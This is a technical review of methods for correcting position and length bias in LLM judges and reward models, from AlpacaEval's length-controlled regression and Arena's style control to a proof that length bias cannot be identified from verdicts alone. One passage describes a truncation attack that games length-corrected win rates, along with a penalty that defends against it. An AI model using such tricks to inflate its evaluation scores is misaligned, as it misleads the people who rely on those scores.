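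Cai and colleagues prove that κ can be estimated without swapping every pair, as long as the comparisons link all the answers together and contain at least one closed loop around which the order effects do not cancel. A swapped pair is the shortest such loop. A triangle also works, because if a judge sees a before b, b before c and c before a, the quality differences around the loop add up to zero and the three log-odds add up to 3κ. Some common designs contain no loop. If a leaderboard compares every candidate only with a baseline and always shows the baseline first, nobody can tell a bonus for the first position from a better baseline.

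An evaluator who has estimated κ on a sample of swapped pairs can judge the rest in a single order, which takes fewer judgments than swapping every pair. Correcting for position can also change a ranking. On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that Claude-v1 ranked first under a statistical model without a position term, while GPT-4 ranked first under a model with one, as it did among human voters. Across four datasets, the position term reduced log loss on held-out verdicts by 14 to 23 percent.

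A single κ fits poorly if a judge's position bias changes from task to task, as Claude Haiku 4.5's does between Xu and colleagues' Moon overviews and the SummEval summaries in *BayesJudge*. The estimates for two other judges are steadier, at −0.08 and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −0.84 and −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. A correction estimated for either of these judges on one task would be roughly right on the other.

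The direction of the bias can also vary within a single dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues found that, on one preference dataset, one of their models gave consistent verdicts on only 37 percent of pairs, favored the first answer on 30 percent and favored the second on 33 percent. A κ fitted to all these pairs would be close to zero and correct almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows a milder version of this pattern on SummEval. *BayesJudge* counts 142 comparisons in which this judge was order-biased, including 68 where the judge picked whichever summary was shown second both times and 38 where it picked whichever was shown first.

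Subtracting the estimated position bias overcorrects when the estimate is too large for a pair. Suppose the fitted κ is 0.8, but the judge has no position bias on a particular pair and gives the better answer, shown first, log-odds of 0.5. Subtracting κ lowers this to −0.3, so the better answer is now more likely to lose. If the judge has seen the pair in both orders, the error cancels when the corrected log-odds are averaged, because 0.8 is subtracted from one and added to the other. The error therefore affects only verdicts from a single order, which are also where a fitted κ saves money.

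### Label-free calibration

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CalibraEval* that treating contradictory verdicts as ties throws away information, and they correct the judge's probabilities instead. An earlier method, PriDe, estimates the average probability the judge gives the label "A" across different arrangements of the answers, then divides the raw probability by that average. This is the same as subtracting a constant on the log-odds scale. CalibraEval replaces the constant with a curve g, which turns the raw probability of "A" into a corrected one.

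To learn the curve, CalibraEval shows each pair in a sample to the judge three times and records the probability of "A" each time.

| Arrangement | Shown first | Shown second | Raw probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: answer 1 | B: answer 2 | s₀ |
| Labels move with the answers | B: answer 2 | A: answer 1 | s₁ |
| Labels stay in place | A: answer 2 | B: answer 1 | s₂ |

The bottom row is an ordinary order swap. The middle row is there because a judge may prefer the letter A itself as well as the first position, and an ordinary swap cannot tell these preferences apart. "A" refers to answer 1 in the top two rows, so the corrected probabilities there should be equal. In the bottom row "A" refers to answer 2, so its corrected probability and the original one should add up to 1. Over all the pairs in the sample, CalibraEval looks for the curve that minimises the sum of

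$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2+[g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2-\lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2$$

The first two terms penalise inconsistency. The third, with λ set to 0.5, rewards corrected probabilities that lie further apart, because a curve that turned every probability into 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless.

The algorithm preserves order: if one raw probability is higher than another, its corrected value is never lower. It sorts the recorded probabilities from smallest to largest and gives each a positive weight. At each point, g is the sum of the weights so far divided by the total, so it can only rise. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Finally, the algorithm fits a rising curve of straight segments through the results to correct probabilities that were not in the sample.

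If the judge in the worked example is biased only toward the first position, its raw probability of "A" for two equally good answers is 0.69. The ideal curve lowers 0.69 to 0.5 and 0.786 to 0.622. CalibraEval is not guaranteed to find this curve. Its objective rewards consistency and spread but contains no information about which verdicts are right. An evaluator still needs trusted labels to check that a corrected probability of 0.8 means the judge is right 80 percent of the time.

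Li and colleagues tested six models on RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. On RewardBench, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 65.3 to 67.1 percent, and the gap between its accuracy when the right answer was A and when it was B, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 16.8 to 5.5. Averaged over the three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 74.2 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 87.35 to 87.44 percent for GPT-4o. PriDe, which only subtracts a constant, brought Llama-3-8B to 73.5 percent, almost two-thirds of that model's gain. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, barely improved, which suggests that current judges with a weak position bias may have little to gain.

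In the main experiments, Li and colleagues learned the curve from the entire test set, which took three calls per pair. With gpt-3.5-turbo, they report that a tenth of the data gave more than 85 percent of the improvement, which would reduce this to about 1.2 calls per pair. CalibraEval needs the probabilities of the labels, so it cannot correct a judge that returns only written verdicts. It also applies one curve to every pair, so two pairs on which the judge gives "A" the same raw probability receive the same correction, even if the judge favors the first answer on one pair and the second on the other.

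### Lists and rubric options

A list of five answers has 120 possible orders, so judging every order soon becomes impractical. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that position bias is also stronger in lists than in pairs. One solution is to sample a few orders. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) runs the same prompt on several shuffled versions of a list and combines the results into one score per answer.

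Rotation balances positions exactly with fewer calls. The four orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every answer in every position once, so n answers need n calls. But B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders, which could matter if the judge compares each answer with the one before it. Adding the rotations of the reversed list, DCBA, makes A come immediately after B just as often, but requires 2n calls.

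Order can affect the score even when the judge sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that grade a text by choosing from a rubric, a list of scores with a description of each. The study rotated both the list and its reverse, which for a five-point scale gives ten orderings and puts each score in each position twice. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often.

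Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues compared ten balanced orderings, ten random orderings and ten repeats of the standard order, using six judges and two datasets with human scores. Balanced orderings correlated better with the human scores than repeats did in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Balanced and random orderings gave almost the same results. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from averaging over different orderings and that exact balance adds little. However, random orderings also spread the scores fairly evenly over the positions, so this comparison cannot show whether the benefit comes from reducing noise or reducing bias.

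A few orderings give most of the benefit. For the judges that improved, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85 percent. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8 percent of that gain, because at temperature 0 the judge returns nearly the same score each time.

The choice of ordering affects which answer wins more than the correlations suggest. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt, the top answer differed between balanced orderings and the standard order on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which chose positions nearly evenly, changed its top answer on 21 to 38 percent of prompts. As in pairwise comparisons, a small average bias can hide order effects on individual answers, and these effects matter in best-of-N sampling because it uses individual scores.

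When one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. It changed them significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and moved a criterion's average by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the score options does not correct this, so the evaluator has to shuffle the criteria as well. Random orders again worked about as well as balanced ones, with correlations to human scores that differed by at most 0.02.

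## Correcting for length by regression and score adjustment

Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove length bias, so an evaluator has to estimate how much extra length shifts a verdict and subtract that amount. Methods differ in where the estimate comes from and in whether they correct a leaderboard's averages or the score of each answer.

### The AlpacaEval regression

The best-known correction dates from 2024 and belongs to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, whose baseline model was then GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a candidate's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds that candidate m beats baseline b on instruction x are

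$$\underbrace{(\theta_m-\theta_b)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of each model's answer to x, and s is the standard deviation of the length difference.

The model term is the candidate's overall lead over the baseline. In the length term, the coefficient φ corresponds to c in the general equation for a verdict. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has less effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gains 0.76φ, one two standard deviations longer gains 0.96φ, and no answer can gain more than φ.

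In the instruction term, γ measures how difficult an instruction is for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly a model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is weak at coding will lose more often on coding instructions, regardless of how long the responses are. Accounting for this variation makes the estimate of φ more precise.

Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the probability of a win across instructions. Suppose a candidate trails the baseline by 0.4 in log-odds, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.61 to the log-odds, which raises the candidate's win rate from the length-controlled 40 percent to 55 percent.

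The corrected figure keeps the useful properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself, because all three terms are zero. Exchanging the two models reverses the sign of every term, so the win rates of m against b and of b against m add to 100 percent. Cruder corrections lose these properties. For example, dividing a win rate of 80 percent by the ratio of the answer lengths would give a score of 160 percent to a model that wrote half as much as the baseline. The regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, so a reader can switch to another baseline without new judgments.

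Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models together to estimate γ for every instruction. They then hold those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves earlier scores unchanged. Because the fits are separate, φ comes from comparing a model with itself, and it is large if the model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is long relative to the baseline's. Treating φ as pure bias assumes that those longer answers are not also the better ones. If a model's answers exceed the baseline's by two or more standard deviations on nearly every instruction, tanh stays close to 1, and the regression cannot separate a bonus for length from the model's quality.

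### Results on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by varying how much the models wrote. They used one prompt to request as much detail as possible and another to request the most concise answer that still contained the necessary information. The table shows four of the six models, all now long out of date.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise / standard / verbose | Length-controlled: concise / standard / verbose |
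|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 |

A one-line prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the correction and by 10 points after it. Mixtral's corrected win rate hardly changed with the prompt. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25 to 10 percent. In percentage points, the improvement was less even. The range for the older GPT-4 only narrowed from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo widened from 5.4 to 6.2. However, both models' win rates had risen, so the swings were smaller in proportion.

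A perfect correction might not bring these ranges to zero, because a model prompted to be concise may leave out something the user wanted and should then lose some comparisons. The test shows how sensitive the win rate is to a verbosity prompt, but not how much of that sensitivity is bias.

Dubois and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07, which is suggestive of an improvement but above the usual 0.05 threshold. Arena is also an imperfect standard for this comparison, because its voters may themselves prefer long answers.

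The correction changed the order of the leaderboard considerably. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged 56 percent of the baseline's length, rose 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's, fell 8 places as its win rate dropped from 34.9 to 30.0. In general, proprietary models gained and open models trained with RLHF lost. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that developers of open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

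### Simpler win rates and the truncation attack

Two simpler corrections were already in use. One, the length-balanced win rate, is the equally weighted average of the candidate's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. If a candidate wins 60 percent of 700 comparisons where its answer is longer and 30 percent of 105 where it is shorter, its raw win rate is 56 percent and its balanced win rate is 45 percent. The balanced rate is noisier than the raw rate because the 105 shorter answers make up half of it.

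The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and a scaled logistic curve worked best.

| Metric | Correlation with Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points above raw win rate after truncation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
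| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column refers to a form of cheating in which an attacker cuts every answer to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. Nearly every short answer then loses, and nearly every full-length answer wins. These verdicts fit a poor model about as well as an excellent one that loses only because its answers are short. If the regression produces the second explanation, the model gets a large φ and a high θ. Setting the length term to zero then credits the model with wins for answers it never wrote. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers this way, its raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9 percent.

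Their defence is to add a small penalty on the size of φ to the quantity the regression minimises, so φ becomes large only if it explains verdicts that θ cannot. The regression then attributes losses first to the model being poor, and only the remainder to length. This lowered the attacker's score from 25.9 to 12.2, and Dubois and colleagues saw almost no effect on honest models. In principle the penalty also leaves some genuine length bias uncorrected, so it has to be weak.

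Even without the penalty, the attack would not have helped in this case, since the four versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of 30.2 percent or more with their answers intact. The attack could still help a weak model that occasionally writes an excellent answer. The length-balanced win rate is far more vulnerable because the few answers left intact can make up most of the "longer" group, which counts for half the score. On GPT-4's truncated answers, the length-balanced win rate was 40.8 points higher than the raw win rate.

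### Style control on Arena and other leaderboards

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to Chatbot Arena itself, which LMSYS then ran. Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's votes. Style control adds terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is

$$\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

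followed by a rescaling that makes the coefficients comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's regression would treat the two gaps of 20 tokens as equal. Arena also estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each.

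Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each Markdown feature. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. An evaluator who controls for only one of two related features will misjudge that feature's effect.

The size of a coefficient does not show how far a particular model will move in the ranking. Controlling for length alone took Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and controlling for Markdown as well took it to 18th. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for Markdown instead raised it to 8th.

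Arena's votes come from people, so its length coefficient measures voters' preference for longer answers, which may be partly reasonable. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression may therefore attribute some of the improvement to length.

The method has changed little since. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), on Arena's current site, still describes the 2024 regression. Arena, then called LMArena, committed to logging every update to its methodology from September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records no change to the length terms between August 2025 and late October 2026.

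In August 2025, Arena switched the default ranking for its search leaderboard to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so a length coefficient estimated on chat could have overcorrected or undercorrected there. In May 2026, Arena extended its regression adjustment to position. It had begun collecting votes inside ongoing chats and found that they favored the model on the left, so it added a term to account for this advantage.

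Other leaderboards use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by people's choices and adjusts for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

These regressions correct the scores of whole models, but best-of-N sampling and training use the scores of individual answers. The data may also lack the model identities and shared instructions that AlpacaEval's regression needs. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses only a collection of answers, their lengths and the rewards a reward model has given them.

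They treat each reward as the answer's quality plus a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they average the rewards of all answers of about that length. The corrected difference between two answers is

$$(r_1-r_2)-\big(\hat r(\ell_1)-\hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

where r is the original reward and r̂(ℓ) is the average reward around length ℓ. Suppose a 400-word answer has a reward of 3.1 and a 150-word answer has 2.6. If answers of about 400 words average 2.4 and answers of about 150 words average 1.6, the long answer is 0.7 above the norm for its length and the short one is 1.0 above. The corrected difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the short answer wins.

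A plain average requires choosing which lengths count as similar. A narrow range leaves too few answers to average, and a wide one hides real changes in the bias. Huang and colleagues address this with locally weighted regression. For each length, the algorithm selects a fixed share of the data, made up of the answers closest in length, and fits a straight line through them, giving the nearest answers the most weight. The line's value at that length is the estimate. The algorithm then repeats the fit several times with less weight on answers whose rewards lie far from the line. The estimates for different lengths can form a curve, so the bias need not grow at the same rate at every length.

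The subtraction is correct only if long and short answers are equally good on average. Even then, it may fail among answers to the same prompt, because the averages pool all prompts. As a partial remedy for data in which average quality differs with length, Huang and colleagues multiply the estimated bias by a constant, so that an evaluator can subtract only part of it. Choosing the constant well requires outside evidence about how much of the relationship between length and score is bias.

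On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. The chart labels this gain as the result of local regression alone, but the text attributes it to a variant that first applies a length penalty. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 9.22 points to a loss of 1.02. A much cruder method, deducting 0.001 from the reward for every character, gained 2.18 points, about 70 percent as much.

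The flat deduction is less dependable because reward models use different scales, so an amount that is negligible for one model can overwhelm another's judgments. Huang and colleagues also had eight reward models rank the 184 systems on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The deduction did not change Eurus-RM-7B's ranking. For internlm2-7b-reward, it lowered the ranking's correlation with length-controlled AlpacaEval from 0.89 to 0.72, while local regression raised it to 0.93. Local regression also adapts to the size of the bias. It reversed fewer preferences for reward models whose scores correlated less with length.

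Across the reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues count this as a success, although even an unbiased judge's scores can correlate with length. The RewardBench results are more informative because they depend on which answer is right.

Huang and colleagues then used the corrected rewards for training. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and they trained a language model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. For Llama-3-8B with one of the reward models, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.8 percent after training on the original rewards, 51.4 percent with the corrected ones, and 50.0 percent with the flat deduction. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.7 percent before training to 60.5 percent with the original rewards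 and 61.9 percent with the corrected ones, so the correction prevented about two-thirds of the drop.

### Fitting a curved bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the bias while training the reward model. They start with ordinary training on pairs with human verdicts, which produces a model with a length bias. They then train a small neural network that sees only the length of an answer and learns to predict its reward. Finally, they continue to train the reward model with a loss that has two parts:

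$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+|\rho(r,\hat r)|$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps the model's rewards consistent with the human verdicts. The second is the size of the correlation ρ between the model's rewards r and the small network's predictions r̂. Lowering it makes the rewards harder to predict from length. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can adjust as the bias changes.

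The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant deduction per token cannot match this shape. A deduction that removes the bias between answers of 50 and 100 tokens will penalize a 500-token answer far too much relative to a 300-token one. However, some of the variation in reward with length may reflect real differences in quality.

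The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for reward models built on two language models. The last column is the accuracy when the better answer is longer minus the accuracy when it is shorter.

| Reward model | All pairs | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat deduction | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 20.8 |
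| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, flat deduction | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 2.7 |

Bias fitting closed most of the gap with little change in overall accuracy. The gap remained positive for both models, so there is no sign that the correction made them favor shorter answers on these pairs. However, the models became worse at recognizing a better answer when it was also longer, by 7 points for Qwen and 12 for Gemma. Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the models merely lost a shortcut that had led them to the right answer for the wrong reason. That is plausible, but the same drop would occur if the correction had removed some legitimate credit for detail. They acknowledge that people often prefer more thorough answers and sometimes ask for them.

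As evidence that quality was preserved, they report that when each reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3 to 72.6 percent for Qwen and from 62.9 to 66.7 percent for Gemma. They did not test the local regression of Huang and colleagues, which can also fit a curve and needs no retraining, so it is unclear how much the additional training helps.

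### Adjusting single answers around a reference length

A judge that checks one answer against a list of criteria may also give higher scores to longer answers, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, adjust for this in a set of medical questions in Chinese. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a judge built on gpt-oss-120b decides whether an answer meets each one. An answer's score S is the share of the available points it earns. The adjusted score is

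$$S_{\text{adj}}=\max\big(0,\;S-\beta\,(L-L_0)\big)$$

where L is the answer's length in characters, L₀ is a reference length and β is the change in score per character. An answer of length L₀ keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. An answer with a safety-critical error scores zero whatever its length.

Estimating β is the difficult part. Zhao, Yang and colleagues varied length within the same model rather than comparing different models, because a more capable model may write more and also meet more criteria. They drew on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of real clinicians' chats that estimates how scores change with length across levels of verbosity. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 284 short clinical scenarios and 122 questions about real laboratory reports. Each model was given a prompt for a concise but complete interpretation,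 a neutral prompt and a prompt for a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500.

For each model and type of question, this gives three points, each with an average length and an average score. The slope of a line through them is the gain in score per character. The model and the questions are the same at all three points, so differences in ability or difficulty cannot explain the slope. The average of the four slopes was 0.058 per 1,000 characters.

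The reference length is the median length of the ordinary answers from all ten tested models, which was 1,730 characters for the laboratory reports. An answer of 2,730 characters with a score of 0.40 therefore drops to 0.34, and an answer of 730 characters with the same score rises to 0.46. Adjusted scores have no upper limit, so a short answer that meets every criterion can score more than 1.

The prompts changed what the models wrote as well as how much. A detailed answer may mention a drug interaction that a concise one omits, and so deserve the extra point. In a separate check on laboratory reports, the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5 percent of individual criteria, which suggests that many of the additional points were deserved. Zhao, Yang and colleagues note that their slope combines the effects of length and content. Subtracting it therefore acts more as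 a penalty on length than as a correction for bias, and it can lower the score of a long answer whose extra content is useful.

A single β also fits some models better than others. On the short scenarios, the slope was 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen, so the shared value of 0.058 deducts too little from DeepSeek and too much from Qwen. The other eight models received the same deduction without any test of how length affected their scores.

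The adjustment left the ranking on laboratory reports unchanged. On the short scenarios, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Zhao, Yang and colleagues keep the unadjusted score as their main result and use the adjusted one as a sensitivity analysis.

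## Why subtracting length can remove real quality

A judge scores four answers. Two are short, with qualities of 0 and 1, and two are long, with qualities of 1 and 2. The judge adds 0.5 to each long answer, so the scores are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. When two answers differ in quality, the better one always scores higher. The judge's only mistake is scoring the long answer of quality 1 above the short one of the same quality.

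An evaluator who doesn't know the size of the bonus might estimate it by regressing the scores on length. With only two lengths, this amounts to comparing averages. The long answers average 2.0 and the short ones 0.5, so the estimate is 1.5, three times the real bonus. Subtracting 1.5 from the long answers leaves them with scores of 0 and 1, the same as the short answers. The long answer of quality 2 now ties with the short answer of quality 1. The long answer of quality 1 ties with the short answer of quality 0 and trails its short equal by 1, after leading it by 0.5 before the correction. Subtracting the real bonus would have left the long answers with scores of 1 and 2, which match their quality.

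### The size of the excess

Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length (0 for short, 1 for long) and c the judge's bonus for length. The judge's score, or apparent quality, is φ = θ + cx. The slope from regressing φ on x is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x)+c\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=c+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last term, the excess, is the slope the evaluator would get by regressing true quality on length. In the example, the covariance and the variance are both 0.25, so the excess is 1.0 and the total slope is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5.

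Subtracting the full slope from every score gives

$$\varphi-\left(c+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)x=\theta-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\,x$$

The judge's bias c no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the corrected scores are 0, 1, 0 and 1 whether the judge adds 0.5 for length, adds 3 or has no bias. The subtraction always removes the whole bias, along with whatever part of quality rises with length. It replaces a bias of c with a bias equal to minus the excess, so it helps only if the excess is smaller than the original bias. Here it turns a bias of +0.5 into one of −1.0.

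The excess can also be negative. Suppose the short answers have qualities of 1 and 2 and the long ones 0 and 1, as might happen on a test set like LLMBar's Neighbor subset, where people usually mark the shorter answer as better. The judge adds 0.5 to each long answer, so the scores are 1, 2, 0.5 and 1.5, and the slope is −0.5. Subtracting this negative slope raises the long answers by another 0.5, which doubles the judge's bias.

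A more flexible curve, such as Huang and colleagues' local regression, has the same problem, because the average reward at each length includes the average quality at that length.

### Why verdicts cannot separate bias from quality

The regression fails because only the sum of the bias and the excess can be estimated from the scores. Xu and colleagues prove that more elaborate models, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a quality score for every answer, a length coefficient and a position bonus, cannot separate the two either, however many verdicts they are fitted to.

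The model gives the log-odds that answer a, shown first, beats answer b as θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ. Now take any number δ, add δ times its length to each answer's quality, and subtract δ from c. The change in the log-odds is

$$\underbrace{\delta\,(x_a-x_b)}_{\text{from quality}}-\underbrace{\delta\,(x_a-x_b)}_{\text{from the length term}}=0$$

The two changes cancel for every pair of answers and every δ, so the predicted verdicts stay the same. No set of comparisons can therefore favor one value of c over another. The table shows three of the infinitely many explanations for the scores in the example.

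| Length coefficient c | Quality of the short answers | Quality of the long answers | Sum of squared deviations from the mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the judge is unbiased and the long answers are much better, while in the bottom row, the judge is badly biased and the long answers are no better. Yet in all three rows, ignoring position, the weaker long answer is predicted to beat the better short answer 62 percent of the time.

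Correcting position bias does not have this problem. *BayesJudge* proves that swapping the order of the answers separates position bias from preference, because the swap changes an answer's position but not its length.

Statisticians draw the same distinction in other fields. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature static if it is the same in every comparison and dynamic if it varies. Home advantage in sports is dynamic, because a team plays some matches at home and others away. The items' scores can absorb a static feature, so its coefficient has no unique value without a further assumption. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) gives formal conditions for a unique solution.

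*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states a similar condition in terms of the rank of a matrix with a row for each comparison and a column for each unknown in the model. A feature's coefficient is identifiable only if no weighted sum of the other columns equals that feature's column. Length does not meet this condition, because multiplying each answer's column by that answer's length and adding the results gives the length column exactly. In the pools of 30 answers that Xu and colleagues used, the model has 32 unknowns (30 quality scores, c and κ), but the matrix has rank 30. One of the two missing dimensions is harmless, since adding the same constant to every quality score never changes a Bradley–Terry prediction. The other is the trade-off between quality and length bias.

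Xu and colleagues say that none of this would surprise a psychometrician. They object that developers of LLM judges report length coefficients as if they were estimates from the verdicts.

### A flat likelihood

The likelihood of a model's settings is the probability, under those settings, of the verdicts the judge returned. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. If one set of settings has a log-likelihood one nat higher than another, the verdicts are e (about 2.7) times as probable under it.

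To see how well the verdicts could determine c, Xu and colleagues computed a profile likelihood. They fixed c at some value, chose the quality scores and position bonus that fit the verdicts best, recorded the log-likelihood, and repeated this for other values of c. A peak in the resulting curve would mean that a particular value of c fits the verdicts best.

They did this for 48 pools of answers with verdicts from four open models. As c ranged from 1 below its fitted value to 1 above, the log-likelihood varied by 0.0000 nats in every pool. The pools ranged from 16 answers with 240 ordered comparisons to 80 answers with 6,320. The extra comparisons in the larger pools added no information about c, because each one has the same predicted probability whichever c the evaluator tries and so lowers the log-likelihood equally at every c.

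Refitting the quality scores for each c is essential. An early version of the test by Xu and colleagues changed c and held everything else fixed, and the log-likelihood dropped sharply. It dropped because the old quality scores no longer matched the new coefficient, so the drop did not show that the verdicts determined c.

### How a prior settles the question

A Bayesian version of the model returns a single value for c despite the flat likelihood, because it includes a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before the verdicts are seen. Xu and colleagues used normal priors centered on zero for the quality scores, c, and κ. Among settings that fit the verdicts equally well, the model returns the one with the highest prior probability, which favors quality scores that are close together. In the table above, the scores are closest together in the bottom row, where the length coefficient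 is three times too large.

If there are enough comparisons to determine each answer's apparent quality φ, the fitted coefficient is

$$\hat c=\frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+1/\tau^2}$$

Here N is the number of answers, λ is how tightly the prior clusters the quality scores, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior on c. If τ is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary regression slope. A smaller τ pulls the estimate toward zero.

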